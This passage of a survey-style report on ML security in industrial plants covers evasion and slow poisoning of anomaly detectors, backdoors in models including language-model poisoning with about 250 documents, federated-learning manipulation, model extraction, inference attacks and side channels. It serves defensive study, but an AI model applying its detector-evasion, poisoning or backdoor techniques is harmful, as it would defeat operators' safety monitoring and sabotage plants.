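Kravchik and Shabtai attribute this to the laws of physics, the continuity of the signals and the logic of the PLCs, which together tightly restrict what an attacker can do. They acknowledge that they tested only the attacks in the recordings, on a model of the plant rather than the plant itself, and that failing to find a harmful signal does not prove that none exists.

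In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Erba, Taormina and colleagues evaded similar detectors on data from two water distribution systems, one simulated with 43 sensors and one real test plant with 82. The crudest method, replaying old normal readings, worked on the simulated system only when the attacker replayed at least 40 of the 43 sensors. Replaying fewer usually increased *recall*, the share of the attack period that the detector flags, compared with not hiding the attack at all, because the old readings were physically inconsistent with the current ones.

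More careful attacks got around this. On the test plant, a white-box attacker who altered 4 of the 82 sensors cut recall from 68% to 12%. A black-box attacker who trained an autoencoder on normal traffic, and used it to make abnormal readings look normal, cut recall to 31% when able to alter every sensor. An attacker who could read and alter only the sensors of a single PLC still cut it to 45%. The black-box method also worked on two other types of neural detector and took about five milliseconds per set of readings. In a live trial on the test plant, the detector caught four of five manipulations when nobody hid them. It caught none when the researchers altered the readings to hide them, although they could alter every reading in that trial.

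The disagreement comes largely from where the false readings go. In Kravchik and Shabtai's experiment, the same false water level had to both mislead the controller and get past the detector. Erba and colleagues assumed that the attacker disturbs the process by other means, such as commands to a valve, and falsifies only the copy of the readings that goes to the detector. Those readings don't have to affect the process, so the attacker can make them look as normal as possible. Physics gives more protection if the detector and the controller receive the same readings, or if the detector has some sensors that the attacker cannot reach. Even then, Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that the protection is partial.

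### Have the detectors learned any physics?

A detector can use physical laws only if it has learned them. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four published detectors, none based on deep learning, by giving them readings that no working plant would produce. In one test, every sensor was stuck at its average value. In another, the readings varied randomly but had the right average and spread. A third test replayed old readings. The table shows recall when the attacker could falsify everything the detector monitored.

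| How the detector works | No concealment | Stuck at average | Random values | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares one sensor's recent pattern with its normal pattern | 63% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Checks rules mined from all the sensors | 47% | 0.05% | 49% | 1% |
| Predicts one sensor from its own past | 28% | 0% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Classifies three sensors together, at two moments 100 time steps apart | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

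Three of the four detectors accepted as normal readings that showed a plant in which nothing moved. Many of the mined rules describe what should follow an event, such as a valve opening. If the readings show no events, the detector does not apply these rules. Erba and Tippenhauer point out that a human operator would probably notice such readings.

The fourth detector resisted the attempts to hide attacks because it compared sensors with one another and over time. When the researchers removed the comparison over time, setting each sensor's reading to its median evaded detection completely. When they removed the comparison between sensors, all of their evasion methods worked. But the detector monitored only three simulated sensors, and its designers had trained it on abnormal data as well as normal data, so its perfect score may not carry over to a full plant. Two of the other detectors were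 reconstructions because the original code was not available. Both flagged less than half of the attack period even before anyone tried to hide the attacks.

### Is the altered reading still dangerous?

An attacker who alters an abnormal reading until the detector accepts it may end up with a truly normal reading that does no harm. This matters when the false values act on the process, as in the SWaT experiment, because counting every accepted reading as a successful evasion then makes the detector look weaker than it is.

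*A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds "support models", which are used to check whether an altered sample is still abnormal. An attack succeeds only if the sample evades the detector and remains abnormal. The score, called empirical robustness, is the size of the change needed relative to the size of the original sample. On the Tennessee Eastman process, it was 0.6 (a 60% change) for a detector based on an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, and 1.11 (a 111% change) for a convolutional one.

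Those changes are far larger than the 0.015 standard deviations that were enough in the benchmark on the same simulated plant. The figures are not directly comparable, because one experiment concerned naming faults and the other detecting cyberattacks, and they measured the size of the changes differently. But they do suggest that hiding a harmful condition is much harder than causing just any mistake. The test only estimates harm, because it relies on support models instead of running the altered readings through the plant.

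### *Baiting AI*: a test on industrial equipment

Most of these results come from simulations or recordings. For *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a rig from industrial controllers, valves, a pump and three tanks that mixes two liquids in a main tank according to a recipe. Five neural networks of different designs monitored the rig for attacks. The researchers trained attacking software by trial and error in a simulation, rewarding it for disturbing the process and avoiding alarms, then tested it on the rig.

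Against a crude attack that made no attempt to hide, the five detectors had a recall of 84% to 99%. Against the stealthier of two trained strategies, recall depended on what the attacker knew:

- With no knowledge of the detector, it fell to about 70%.
- With partial knowledge, it fell to between 28% and 37%.
- With full knowledge, it was 0.1% or less.

The black-box figure makes the detectors look better than they were, because the share of alarms that were correct also fell, from at least 82% to about 51%. When roughly half of the alarms are false, operators may well start to ignore them.

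The same actions disturbed a physical process and avoided detection, which weakens the objection that an undetected attack may be harmless. In validation runs, the attacker's chosen settings reduced throughput by about 4%. The attack also carried over from simulation to equipment, which the experiments on recordings could not show.

The result is limited because the attacker was already on the network between the controller and the field devices, where an intruder can do damage without fooling any model. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the approach to work better on batch processes such as blending and dosing, where small irregularities are normal, than on fast motion control or safety loops. They also did not test detectors based on physical rules, so their results do not settle the dispute over those detectors.

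They also suggest using the trained attacker to produce examples for adversarial training. Erba and colleagues point out that this is not an option for a detector trained only on normal data, because it has no class of attacks to learn from. The owner of a plant with such a detector may benefit more from keeping its details secret. On this rig, the detector caught most of the attack when the attacker didn't know those details, but almost none of it when the attacker did.

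## Can training data or a bought-in model be corrupted?

Training data and bought-in models can both be corrupted, although the experiments so far have used recordings, simulations and design files rather than working plants. Poisoning and backdoors change the model itself, so the damage can remain after the attacker has left, whereas evasion lasts only as long as the attacker keeps altering the inputs.

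### Why factories keep retraining

A model that was accurate in January may be wrong by June because the data it receives has changed, which engineers call *drift*. Bearings wear, a new batch of plastic reflects light differently, or the lighter maker adds a red shell to a line that has only made blue ones. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites two sets of recordings from the same test plant. The data had drifted so much between them that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one.

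Kiribuchi and colleagues treat regular retraining on operating data as a normal part of an AI system's design. An attacker who controls a sensor and fails to corrupt the model can therefore try again at the next retraining.

The first training run can be corrupted too. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that research on poisoning industrial detectors has concentrated on retraining and largely neglected the original recordings of "normal" operation. If engineers make those recordings while a valve is leaking or an intruder is already altering readings, the detector learns to accept the leak or the intrusion.

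### Slow poisoning, step by step

Suppose an anomaly detector monitors the temperature of the resin vessel. The mean is 80 °C, the standard deviation is 0.5 °C, and the detector raises an alarm at readings more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, so above 81.5 °C. To follow drift, it updates the mean after every reading that raises no alarm:

new mean = 0.99 × old mean + 0.01 × reading

An attacker who controls the sensor reports a temperature just under 81.5 °C. This raises the mean to 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 81.5 = 80.015 °C, an increase of 0.03 standard deviations. The alarm limit rises by the same amount, so the next false reading can be slightly higher. After 100 such updates, the mean has risen by 3 standard deviations to 81.5 °C, and the detector accepts readings up to 83 °C. With one update an hour, the attack takes about four days and never raises an alarm.

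The attack works because the detector compares each reading only with its own latest mean. Engineers can also keep a *frozen reference set* of readings from a period when staff had checked the plant by hand. If they compare each new mean with this reference and investigate any difference of more than 1 standard deviation, they catch this attack at the 34th update.

A cap on total drift is stricter. If the mean cannot move more than 1 standard deviation from the reference without an engineer's approval, the detector will never accept a reading above 80 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 82 °C. A cap on each step would not help much, because the attacker's steps are tiny.

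Engineers could also look for long runs of readings on one side of the mean. If normal readings follow a bell curve, only about 2% are more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, so ten such readings in a row would be very suspicious. An attacker can avoid this check by shifting the mean more slowly. False readings that average half a standard deviation above the mean would need 600 updates to move it by 3 standard deviations.

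For a more complicated model, the reference set should include past faults. After each retraining, engineers can run the new version on these faults and reject it if it misses any that the old version caught. This check doesn't protect against an attack unlike any of the stored faults.

### Poisoning detectors in water plants

Real detectors compare several readings over time, which makes them harder to corrupt. Kravchik and Shabtai found in 2019 that evasion was difficult when the same false reading had to mislead both the controller and the detector. Kravchik and colleagues kept that restriction but also let the attacker falsify the sensor's readings during earlier retraining. The attacker controlled one sensor and had full knowledge of the detector. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm, so the poisoned data also had to pass as normal.

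The detector was an autoencoder that raised an alarm when the gap between a signal and its rebuilt version stayed above 0.2, with every signal scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The researchers tried two ways of making the poisoned data. The simpler one moves from the normal signal towards the planned false one in the largest steps that don't trigger an alarm. The other uses gradients to calculate how each addition to the training data would change the finished model.

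The researchers chose seven attacks from the recordings of SWaT, the water treatment test plant in Singapore. In each, a false water level makes a tank overflow or run low. They tested each attack on four versions of the detector, which examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings at a time. The simple method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the gradient method in 20. With two readings at a time, the simple method usually needed one to three poisoned samples. With 30, it failed for one attack and needed between 5 and 39 samples for the others.

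A "sample" here is a long stretch of signal, not a single reading. In tests on artificial signals, ten samples together were as long as the original training set, and many attacks needed several times that amount. Over that time, ordinary changes in the plant could undo the poisoning, or an operator might notice it.

The high alarm threshold also helped the attacker. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.05 caused no false alarms on the SWaT data. When three of the seven attacks were run at 0.1, they needed more samples and many attempts failed. Examining 30 readings at a time instead of one also did little harm to the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score fell from 0.846 to 0.828. Running a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side worked better still on artificial signals, where one attack that needed 8 samples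 against the first and 5 against the second needed 62 against the pair.

### When the plant reacts to the poison

Because a plant reacts to false readings in ways a recording can't capture, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) attacked the Tennessee Eastman simulation while it was running in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. They designed four attacks, each of which falsifies one flow reading for about two to three hours, to make the plant shut down only after the false readings had stopped. The table shows how many alerts the detector raised.

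| False reading | Cause of the shutdown | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material feed, too high | Reactor pressure too high or stripper level too low | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| Separator outflow, too high | Stripper level too high | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| Separator outflow, too low | Separator level too low | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| Separator outflow, fixed value | Separator level too low | 133 | 0 | 4 |

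The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful. All four attacks succeeded, but they were much harder to carry out than the attacks on recordings. The plant's controllers reacted to each false reading and changed other signals, which could set off the detector. The same attack might cause a shutdown or have no effect depending on when it started, and the poisoning made an early shutdown more likely. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the process would respond and another to predict shutdowns, using data from many simulated attacks. An intruder could not practise like that unnoticed on a working plant, but might be able to on a good simulator of it.

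The attacker also needed to know what kind of detector the plant used. In 70 tests on artificial signals, poisoned data made for an autoencoder-based detector never hid the attack from a detector built on a convolutional network, although it reduced that detector's error.

### Backdoors

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg made this danger widely known with *BadNets* in 2017. They trained a model on pictures of American road signs, including stop signs that carried a small sticker and were labelled "speed limit". The finished model read ordinary signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with the sticker for a speed-limit sign. When they retrained it to read Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. Integrators adapt pretrained models in much the same way, so they cannot rely on retraining to remove a backdoor.

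Garg later helped to test a backdoor in chip design. When a factory prints a circuit onto silicon, light can blur neighbouring shapes together and cause a short circuit. Designers call the places where this is likely *lithographic hotspots*. Designers can find these hotspots by simulation, but a neural network is much faster. In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020) asked whether a dishonest designer could hide hotspots from such a network.

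The designer in their scenario can only contribute layouts to the company's training data. They have no control over the training and cannot falsify labels, break design rules or add hotspots on purpose. Some of the layouts they contribute are harmless, contain a small extra piece of metal and are correctly labelled as having no hotspot. The network learns that this piece of metal means "no hotspot". Later, the designer adds the same shape to a layout that does have a hotspot.

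Liu and colleagues added 7,586 such layouts to 177,218 clean ones, so they made up about 4% of the total. The network trained on this data classified 97% of the hotspots with the added shape as harmless, but stayed accurate on ordinary layouts. Checking the labels wouldn't have exposed the attack, because they were all correct. The company could still catch the defects by simulating a random sample of the layouts the network passed. Adding similar shapes to layouts with hotspots during training should also weaken the false association. The experiment used one network design and always put the shape in a preset position, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work under other conditions.

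Researchers have since turned to models that read sensor data. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes attacks that aim to make a fault look normal, cause a false alarm or point to the wrong component. If the model points to the wrong component, a crew might replace a good pump while the broken one keeps running. The trigger has to be a pattern that the plant could physically produce, so the attacker has fewer options than one who puts a sticker on a road sign.

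### How a backdoor could enter the plant

In the lighter factory, a backdoor could arrive in the pretrained model that the integrator downloads. Testing the finished system on a thousand real lighters, or two thousand, would not reveal the backdoor if none of them carried the trigger.

The integrator is even better placed than the model's supplier to plant a backdoor and use it, because it chooses the training images, delivers the finished file and may return to service the machine. Most integrators have little reason to sabotage their customers, but someone who broke into an integrator's computers could sabotage them without the integrator's knowledge, and might reach several factories at once.

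A backdoor can be difficult to remove even after someone has found it. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) notes that repairing a model by retraining it or removing parts of the network interrupts operation, which is impractical for robots that run continuously.

### How many poisoned examples are enough?

Poisoning a language model can take about the same number of documents however large its training set is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added poisoned documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, that was only 0.00016%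 of the training text.

In *fine-tuning*, the later training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model normally goes through.

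The result matters most for factories that use language-model assistants and is much weaker evidence about small models that read sensors. One of Kravchik and colleagues' autoencoders has 68,160 parameters, so the smallest language model in the 2025 experiment is nearly 9,000 times as large. The amount of poison the autoencoders needed was also not constant, and generally rose with the size of the change the attacker wanted to hide. In a factory with only 1,000 inspection images, 250 poisoned ones would be a quarter of the data, and somebody would probably notice them. Even so, a factory should not assume it is safe because only a tiny share of its data comes from outsiders.

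### Training shared between plants

In federated learning, a dishonest participant doesn't need to poison any data, because it can send the server whatever parameter changes it likes. Suppose the three lighter makers train a model together and the server averages their changes. For one parameter, the two honest companies send +0.2 and +0.4. The third wants the result to be −1, so it sends −3.6:

(0.2 + 0.4 − 3.6) / 3 = −1

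If a participant can guess roughly what the others will send, it can set every parameter this way. It could make the shared model useless, or add a backdoor so that the model passes cracked shells with a particular mark but otherwise works well.

*Robust averaging* limits the influence of extreme values. The server might take the median, which here is 0.2 instead of −1. The dishonest company can still move the result anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and it can push in the same direction every month, much like the attacker at the resin vessel. If two of the three companies cooperate, they can set the median to any value.

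Robust averaging also works less well when honest companies differ. If only one of them makes metal lighters, its changes to the model will look extreme, and the server may discard what the model needs to learn about metal. The changes can also leak information about a company's data. Partners can encrypt them so that the server can compute only their total, but then it cannot check them individually.

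### Provenance, signatures and outlier removal

A *provenance record* shows where each piece of training data came from, who labelled or changed it, and when. If the lighter maker discovers that one labelling firm was dishonest, it can remove that firm's images and retrain. Without a record, it might have to discard all its images. But the record doesn't show whether the data is true. In the chip experiment, every record would have accurately listed an authorised designer and a correct label.

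A *digital signature* is a code, made with a secret key, that no longer matches if anyone changes the data. It can reveal that an intruder has altered readings in the historian or that someone has tampered with a model after its supplier signed it, but not that the data was already false when it was signed. Kravchik and colleagues assume an attacker who may replace a sensor or influence it from outside, in which case a signature would only certify the false reading. They also note that industrial devices often have little computing power and use old protocols without modern security, so many could not sign their readings.

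*Supplier disclosure* means that the seller of a model lists the datasets, earlier models and subcontractors behind it. When someone finds a poisoned public dataset, the buyer can check whether its model is affected. The list may be incomplete, because a supplier can deliberately leave things out or may not know what its own suppliers did. An entry such as "text from the public web" would also be too vague to help find 250 poisoned documents.

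*Outlier removal* deletes training examples that look unusual. It catches crude poisoning, such as a temperature of 200 °C among readings near 80 °C, but misses the slow attacks because each of their readings looks normal.

An attacker may even be able to leave the measure of unusualness exactly the same. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes such an attack on the data from which engineers design a controller. The check uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a set of readings is from the average while allowing for how the readings normally vary together. For two standardised, unrelated readings a and b, it is

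distance = √(a² + b²)

The readings (1, 2) and (1, −2) are equally far from the average, so changing one into the other doesn't affect the score. Many such changes can distort the relationships that the controller depends on. The attacker in the paper needs to know the true model of the system and to control the sensor channel while the engineers collect the data. If the attacker meets both conditions, removing the highest-scoring readings won't remove the poisoned data.

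### Poisoning or ordinary drift?

The detector's own numbers may not be enough to distinguish a real temperature rise from a slow attack. If the vessel's temperature really rises by 0.005 standard deviations per update, the detector's mean lags behind, and the readings settle at about half a standard deviation above it. The slow attacker who reports values half a standard deviation above the mean produces the same pattern. In both cases, the mean rises by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 standard deviations per update.

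An operator therefore needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control. A technician can measure the temperature with a handheld instrument. A second fixed sensor also helps, but Kravchik and colleagues warn that backup sensors often share a location, protection and supplier, so an attacker may be able to falsify them all. Checking a different quantity, such as the vessel's pressure or its use of cooling water, is better.

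Maintenance records can also help, because drift caused by a worn bearing should disappear when a crew replaces the bearing. If the drift continues, or appears only in the data used for retraining, the operator has reason to suspect tampering. The operator can also retrain the model without data from the suspect sensor or supplier and see which decisions change. If the retrained model starts catching one particular kind of defect again, that change is worth investigating.

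None of these checks proves intent, because a badly calibrated sensor can leave the same evidence as one whose readings were falsified. In either case, the operator should stop retraining on that sensor's data and go back to the last version of the model that passed the reference tests.

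## How can a model reveal a manufacturer's secrets?

A model can reveal a manufacturer's secrets through its answers, its parameters and the updates that companies exchange when they train it together. An attacker can steal these secrets without changing how well the model works, so testing it against a frozen reference set would not detect the attack.

### What a trained model holds

A plant's secrets include its recipes, its set points (the target temperatures, pressures and speeds), its tolerances, the geometry of its parts, its yield and the names of its suppliers. Much of this information is scattered across drawings, databases and the memories of experienced operators, but training condenses it into a model. The soft sensor in the resin plant reduces years of batches and laboratory samples to a few numbers that relate temperature and pressure to the progress of the reaction. The model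 that inspects lighters contains the company's working definition of an acceptable crack, which may be looser than the definition it gives customers.

CISA and its partners distinguish engineering records, such as logic diagrams and schematics, from readings of temperature, pressure or flow. The records stay valuable for years, while the readings soon lose their use. But the agencies warn that once a model has trained on the readings, they may remain "stored (statistically) for a longer period of time". Deleting old readings from the historian therefore doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

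### Copying a simple model

Suppose the soft sensor calculates

conversion = 0.8 × temperature + 3 × pressure − 0.2 × flow + 4

where conversion is the percentage of raw material that has reacted. A rival knows that the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds a constant, but doesn't know the four numbers. If the rival can choose the inputs and see the output, four queries are enough:

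| Query | Temperature (°C) | Pressure (bar) | Flow (l/min) | Output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4 | 50 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 81 | 4 | 50 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 80 | 5 | 50 | 73.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 4 | 51 | 69.8 |

Queries 2, 3 and 4 each change one input by one unit, so their differences from query 1 are the three multipliers: 0.8, 3 and −0.2. The constant is 70 − 64 − 12 + 10 = 4. A linear model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, and *d* + 1 queries are enough to find them exactly, provided each query adds new information. The rival can now estimate conversion without collecting years of laboratory samples. It also learns that one extra bar of pressure raises conversion as much as an extra 3.75 °C, which could help it design a cheaper process.

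A model can reveal more per query if it also explains its decisions. When an operator asks why a part was rejected, a common explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For the toy bearing model (score = 2 × vibration + 0.1 × temperature rise, with a fault above 10), the smallest change from a vibration of 4 and a temperature rise of 30 is to lower vibration by about 0.499 and temperature rise by about 0.025. These changes are in the same 20 to 1 ratio as the weights, and the changed reading lies on the threshold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that one such explanation is enough to recover all the parameters of a linear classifier, if it uses a suitable measure of distance.

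An intruder who can only read the historian, the plant's database of process records, cannot choose the inputs. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (2023) deals with this case and points out that a controller's parameters are often the valuable part, because engineers spent a lot of time and money finding them. A well-run plant has some accidental protection because its operating conditions vary little. If the pressure is always 4 bar, the intruder cannot separate the effect of pressure from the model's constant term, however many records they have.

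### Copying a neural network

An attacker usually copies a neural network by training a new one on the original's inputs and outputs, as in Pozdnyakov and colleagues' black-box attack on the simulated chemical plant. More efficient versions query the original on the inputs where the copy is least certain. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attackers who have data similar to the original training set from those who have none and must generate inputs by trial and error. A rival manufacturer of lighters is in the first group because it has many pictures of lighters.

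*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes accurate copies of a model, which do the job well, from faithful copies, which give the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. The rival wants an accurate copy, but the dishonest shell supplier would prefer a faithful one, because it needs to know which cracked shells the original will pass. Faithful copies also make evasion easier, because more of the changes that fool the copy will fool the original too.

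Copying a model can take far less time than training the original. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) copied a model of 128 million parameters that had taken 56 hours to train on a graphics processor. The copy had 11 million parameters and took about five minutes, or 0.15% of the time, and its results stayed close to the original's on all the test datasets. The five minutes exclude the work of obtaining the original model's answers. The original also returned a long list of numbers describing each input, which gives an attacker much more information than "good" or "bad".

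A second method recovers the parameters themselves. Many networks are built from units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The output of such a network is linear in patches, like a surface made of flat tiles. Within one tile, an attacker can measure the slopes as with the soft sensor. At the edge of a tile, one unit switches on or off, and the sudden change in the slopes reveals that unit's weights. The attacker finds enough edges to work out the first layer, then continues with the next.

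Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this method to copy a network of 100,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits. It took about 3 million (2^21.5) queries and less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003 (2^−25). A network of 4,000 parameters took about 370,000 queries. Some industrial models are in this size range, including one of the autoencoders that Kravchik and colleagues poisoned.

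The attack by Carlini and colleagues needed precise numerical outputs, but cryptographers have been removing that requirement. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) tackle models that return only a label. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) tackles image models whose design the attacker doesn't know. A company can no longer assume that hiding the confidence score or the design makes exact copying impossible.

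Sending 3 million queries to a cloud service that answers 100 a second would take about eight hours. The shell supplier could never send that many, because each of its queries is a physical part.

A rival that copies a neural network still has to work out the manufacturer's secrets, because the network's parameters don't state them directly. It can take as long as it likes to test the copy, for example by widening a crack in an image of a part until the network's verdict changes. The width at which this happens reveals the manufacturer's tolerance for cracks.

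### Was a particular plant's data used?

*Membership inference* tests whether a model was trained on data that the attacker already holds. It works because models tend to make smaller errors on their training data. The attacker trains imitation models, some with the data in question and some without, and checks which group the real model resembles.

In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could identify the customers whose data had been used to train models that forecast electricity use. They trained each model on hourly readings from 20 customers in Portugal and left out another 20. The best attack used 64 imitation models and identified 73% of the training customers, on average over five runs, without wrongly naming any of the others. Recognising one short stretch of readings was much harder. The best attack identified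 6.7% of the stretches used in training while wrongly naming 0.1% of those that were not.

The attack reached 73% only when the attacker could train the imitation models on data from the very customers in question, which is a generous assumption. When the models were trained only on other customers' data, the best result was 13%. Success also fell as the number of customers grew, so a vendor that trains on thousands of machines exposes each of them less.

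A rival would usually learn a single fact. For example, it might learn that a maintenance vendor's model was trained on readings from a competitor's press, so the competitor is probably a customer. Sometimes the fact is valuable. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (Lee, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who shows a model images of chips made with 32-nanometre and 90-nanometre processes. If the model is much more confident about the 32-nanometre chips, its owner has probably been working with that kind.

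### Facts about the whole dataset

In *property inference*, an attacker tries to learn a statistic of the training data, such as the share of parts that failed inspection. The attacker trains many imitation models on datasets where the statistic is known, then trains another model to recognise the statistic from their parameters or outputs.

The clearest figures come from banking. In *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a bank shares a model that predicts which customers will open a long-term deposit. The attacker wants to know whether more than 5% of the customers in the training data had defaulted on their loans. The experiment repeated this with 100 different splits of the data. When the defence was designed for a fixed attacker, an attacker who adapted to the model answered correctly 60% of the time with the parameters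 and 61% with queries alone. A defence designed for adaptive attackers reduced these figures to 55% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A 60% chance of getting one yes-or-no answer right is weak evidence for a business decision. The attacker also needed similar data of its own to train the imitation models, but industrial competitors have such data. The lighter maker's rival could use its own images to build datasets with different scrap rates, then try the same method to estimate the lighter maker's yield and, from that, its costs.

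Property inference reveals general facts about a dataset, and for a manufacturer such a fact may be the secret. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) considers property inference a minor privacy risk because it reveals nothing about a particular person, which is reasonable for personal data. The inferred fact could also help a saboteur. In an example from *Lessons Learned* (2022), operators of critical infrastructure train an anomaly detector together, and an attacker uses it to infer what kinds of computers they run and adapts malware to them. Kiribuchi and colleagues noted in 2025 that MITRE's ATLAS did not cover property inference, so a company that worked only from that catalogue could have overlooked it.

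### Rebuilding data from shared training

The parameter changes or gradients that partners send in federated learning can contain their data almost in plain sight.

Suppose the resin maker trains the linear soft sensor on a single batch, with a temperature of 80 °C, a pressure of 4 bar and a flow of 50 l/min. The model predicts 70% conversion and the laboratory measures 68%, so the error is 2. If the loss is the squared error, the gradient for the constant is 2 × error = 4. The gradient for each multiplier is the same number times the input:

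temperature: 4 × 80 = 320  
pressure: 4 × 4 = 16  
flow: 4 × 50 = 200

Whoever receives these gradients can divide them by 4 to get the plant's settings of 80, 4 and 50. They can also use the divisor to work out the error of 2, and therefore the laboratory result.

Averaging the gradients over several batches obscures each batch's temperature. If a second batch ran at 90 °C with an error of 1, its gradients would be 2 for the constant and 180 for temperature. The averages for the two batches would be 3 and 250, and dividing 250 by 3 gives 83.3 °C, which matches neither batch.

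For a deeper network, the attacker starts with invented data, calculates the gradient it would produce and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the real one. *Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that this can work even if the attacker sees only updated parameters, because an attacker who knows the step size can calculate the gradient from the change in the parameters.

*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt electricity readings from the gradients of forecasting models, with error measured on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. When a temporal convolutional network trained on one example at a time, the error was 0.081 for the day of readings used as input and practically zero for the following day, which the model was learning to predict. With four examples at a time, the input error rose to 0.554, but it fell to 0.163 when the attack also assumed that the load follows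 a repeating pattern. That assumption probably holds for factories that run the same shifts every day.

A rival that obtained such curves would see when the plant ran and how hard. Chip-making data are even more sensitive. Several firms might jointly train a model on microscope images of circuits to detect tampering or counterfeits. Lee and colleagues trained such a model and showed that an attacker could recover images from the gradients. They found the attack harder with complex models and high-resolution images.

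These experiments give the attacker many advantages. Meijer and colleagues' attacker runs the server, knows the model's design and training settings, has similar data and receives a gradient after every training step. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that such attacks have worked under ideal conditions but have been tested much less against practical systems. *Hear No Evil* (2025) reports that large batches limit reconstruction, and it proposes a check that detects when a server has altered the model to make the gradients more revealing. The check does not protect against a server that follows the rules but keeps the gradients it receives. Partners can guard against that by encrypting their updates, though encryption also makes poisoned updates harder to spot.

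### Leaks from the computer and leaks from the machine

A *side channel* is a physical trace of a computation or process, such as its timing, power use or sound. Some side channels reveal information about the model. A network's response time can show how many layers it has, because each layer takes time to compute (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, 2021). Power measurements can reveal more, but the attacker normally needs to be close to the hardware, as the buyer of an inspection machine would be.

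Other side channels reveal a product's design, even if the plant uses no machine learning. A 3D printer follows a list of movement commands called G-code, and its motors produce different sounds and magnetic fields with each movement. An attacker can record these and train a model to translate the recordings back into commands. Jamarani, Tu and Hei (2024) did this with a smartphone in *Practitioner Paper* and report an average error of 4.47% on a plain design. *A Non-Line-of-Sight, Multi-Modality-based Side-Channel IP Theft Attack on Additive Manufacturing* (2026) uses two smartphones that need no view of the printer. *One Video to Steal Them All* (2025) needs no planted device because it uses footage from the camera that operators already have to watch for failed prints.

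*QuietPrint* (Ghazi Asgar and Reddy, 2026) proposes small changes to the G-code to keep sound recordings from revealing a part's design, without needing loudspeakers or noise-cancelling equipment. These changes would not help against the camera, so the company has to protect the video as it would a design drawing.

### Disclosure without an attack

A manufacturer may hand over its secrets voluntarily. If a maintenance vendor trains one model on readings from all its customers, as the contract may allow, what the model learns from the best-run plant improves the product the vendor sells to that plant's competitors.

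CISA and its partners advise operators to set a data usage policy for vendors that covers where data stays and how the vendor transmits, encrypts and stores it. They also suggest asking whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. A foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders about the data, regardless of the contract's terms.

Employees can also leak secrets through hosted assistants. An engineer who pastes a drawing into one to check a tolerance has sent the drawing to another company. Even if the provider never trains on it, the provider may store it, and someone who steals the engineer's account can read it. Samsung restricted its employees' use of such tools in 2023 after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. The agencies advise against sharing sensitive data with models, especially when an outside party hosts them.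 But if a company bans these tools, employees may turn to private accounts that it cannot see. An approved assistant on the company's own servers would avoid most of these risks, although prompt injection could still make it disclose documents.

### Is it easier to steal the files?

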